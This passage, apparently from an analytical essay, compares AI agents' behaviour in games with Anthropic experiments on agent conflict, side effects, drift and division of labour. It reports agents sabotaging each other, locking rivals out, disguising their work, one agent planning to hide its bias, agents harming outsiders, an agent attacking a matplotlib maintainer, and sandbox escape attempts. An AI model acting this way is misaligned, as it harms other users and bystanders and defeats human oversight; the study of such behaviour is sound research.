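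Every model tested quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. The agents shut down one another's programs, disabled accounts and disguised their own work as someone else's. In some episodes, one agent won by locking the rest out. In other episodes, all but one gave up. There were also episodes in which the agents worked out that they had conflicting orders, apologised, cleaned up and asked for a human.

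With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of episodes ended in a truce, while most of those with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. The 98 per cent counts only how episodes ended, and Mythos 5 sometimes locked the others out before making peace. In several episodes, its agents held a contest to see which language was fastest, and the losers gave up the job their user had assigned. One agent proposed tests it expected to win and reminded itself not to look as if it was choosing them for that reason.

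Bed Wars can't show how agents behave in such a conflict, because players are assigned enemies and rewarded for fighting them. On the shared machine, all three agents had legitimate orders, and if one won, the other two users didn't get what they had asked for. It was more useful for an agent to notice that the instructions clashed and take the problem to a person. A Minecraft experiment could create a similar conflict, for example by telling three agents to build different houses on the same plot, but the contests researchers have run so far don't.

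The study also gives a reason to distrust the reputations models earn in games. Sonnet 4.6 tried hardest to arrange truces in Jacky Liang's battle game, but on the shared machine it was among the worst models at reaching one. The agents in Liang's game knew they had rivals, while those on the shared machine first had to discover why their work kept disappearing. The same model could therefore have been good at bargaining and bad at guessing what others wanted.

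The conflict was still staged, on machines set up for the purpose. Anthropic based it on behaviour it had seen in real use but doesn't say how often that behaviour occurs.

### Side effects

The evidence that agents' behaviour in Minecraft carries over to settings outside it is strongest for side effects. In the intrusions, agents harmed outsiders while pursuing an assigned task, as agents in Minecraft have done. Lynch and colleagues mention another real case. After a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used software library, rejected an autonomous agent's contribution, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reconsider.

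How often agents behave this way is a separate question. Anthropic ran two sets of simulations with eight models. One set used the security exercise with no permitted solution, and the other used ordinary software and data tasks that an agent could finish only by testing or crossing the boundary of its sandbox.

| Model | Severe harm in the security exercise | Attempts to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
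| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is zero, so a model's rank in one test doesn't help predict its rank in the other, although eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. Anthropic warns against using these tests to rank models precisely, because the results depend on details of the automated tester that ran each scenario. If results differ this much between two simulations from the same company, broken windows in Minecraft are unlikely to predict how often a model will damage anything at work.

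### Drift

Agents have also drifted from their instructions outside games, in experiments with coding and simulated investing. The intrusions provide a measure of how quickly an agent can stop following a limit. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 to touch only the systems named in its task, Mythos 5 stopped 90 per cent of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40 per cent of the time if it had taken three more turns since. This supports the idea that an agent's own recent actions can outweigh an instruction, as they may have done when Diamond Maximizer moved from diamond ore to gold.

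But the diamond agent abandoned its goal and built a castle, while the models in the intrusions kept theirs for many hours and neglected the limits on how to pursue it. In this respect, the intrusions contradict the idea that behaviour in the game simply carries over to other settings. They involved much newer models, and the goal was hard to reach rather than merely repetitive. An agent that drifts away from its goal is also much less dangerous than one that keeps pursuing it.

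### Caution after a loss

There is almost no evidence on whether agents are cautious after something has gone wrong. The Civ50 researchers' remark about coding agents is an impression, and it concerns actions that look risky rather than what agents do after a failure. The intrusions are evidence against such caution, since the internal research model searched more widely after losing its target. The early Opus 4.6 did try to quit after its mistake, but the mistake had made the task impossible, so quitting was sensible and may not have been caution.

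Some agents on the shared machine became passive after others had repeatedly destroyed their work. This is the closest parallel to the colonists in their shelters, but an agent may also have stopped because it realised the fight was harming a colleague. One could test this directly by deleting half of a coding agent's work partway through a long task, restoring it within a minute, and checking whether the agent then asked for permission more often or attempted smaller changes. Restoring the work would keep the loss as minor as a death in Minecraft.

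### Spontaneous roles

Agents outside games also divide up work without being told to. Anthropic gave 45 agents a forum to talk in and identical instructions to look for security flaws in 15 software projects. The agents built their own tools and came to specialise in different kinds of flaw, much as the Gemini agents had settled into gathering food or making tools.

It is less clear that the specialisation helped. The team running on Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws, compared with 21 for agents working separately, but it processed about four times as much text. Roughly half of the flaws the team found were in parts of the software that the separate agents were not told to search. In the parts both groups searched, they found about the same number of flaws for the amount of text they processed.

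Copies of a model can also fail to divide the work because they all have the same idea. When 30 agents started building a game at the same moment, 18 each created a separate version of the code under the same name. In another experiment, agents sharing a limited system sent 2.4 million requests in one run and got 117 accepted. The same uniformity may explain why nearly all the Civ50 agents wrote to Ada first. Anthropic does not report agents choosing a leader for themselves in any of its experiments, so it is unknown whether a software team of fifty agents would end up with one in the same way.
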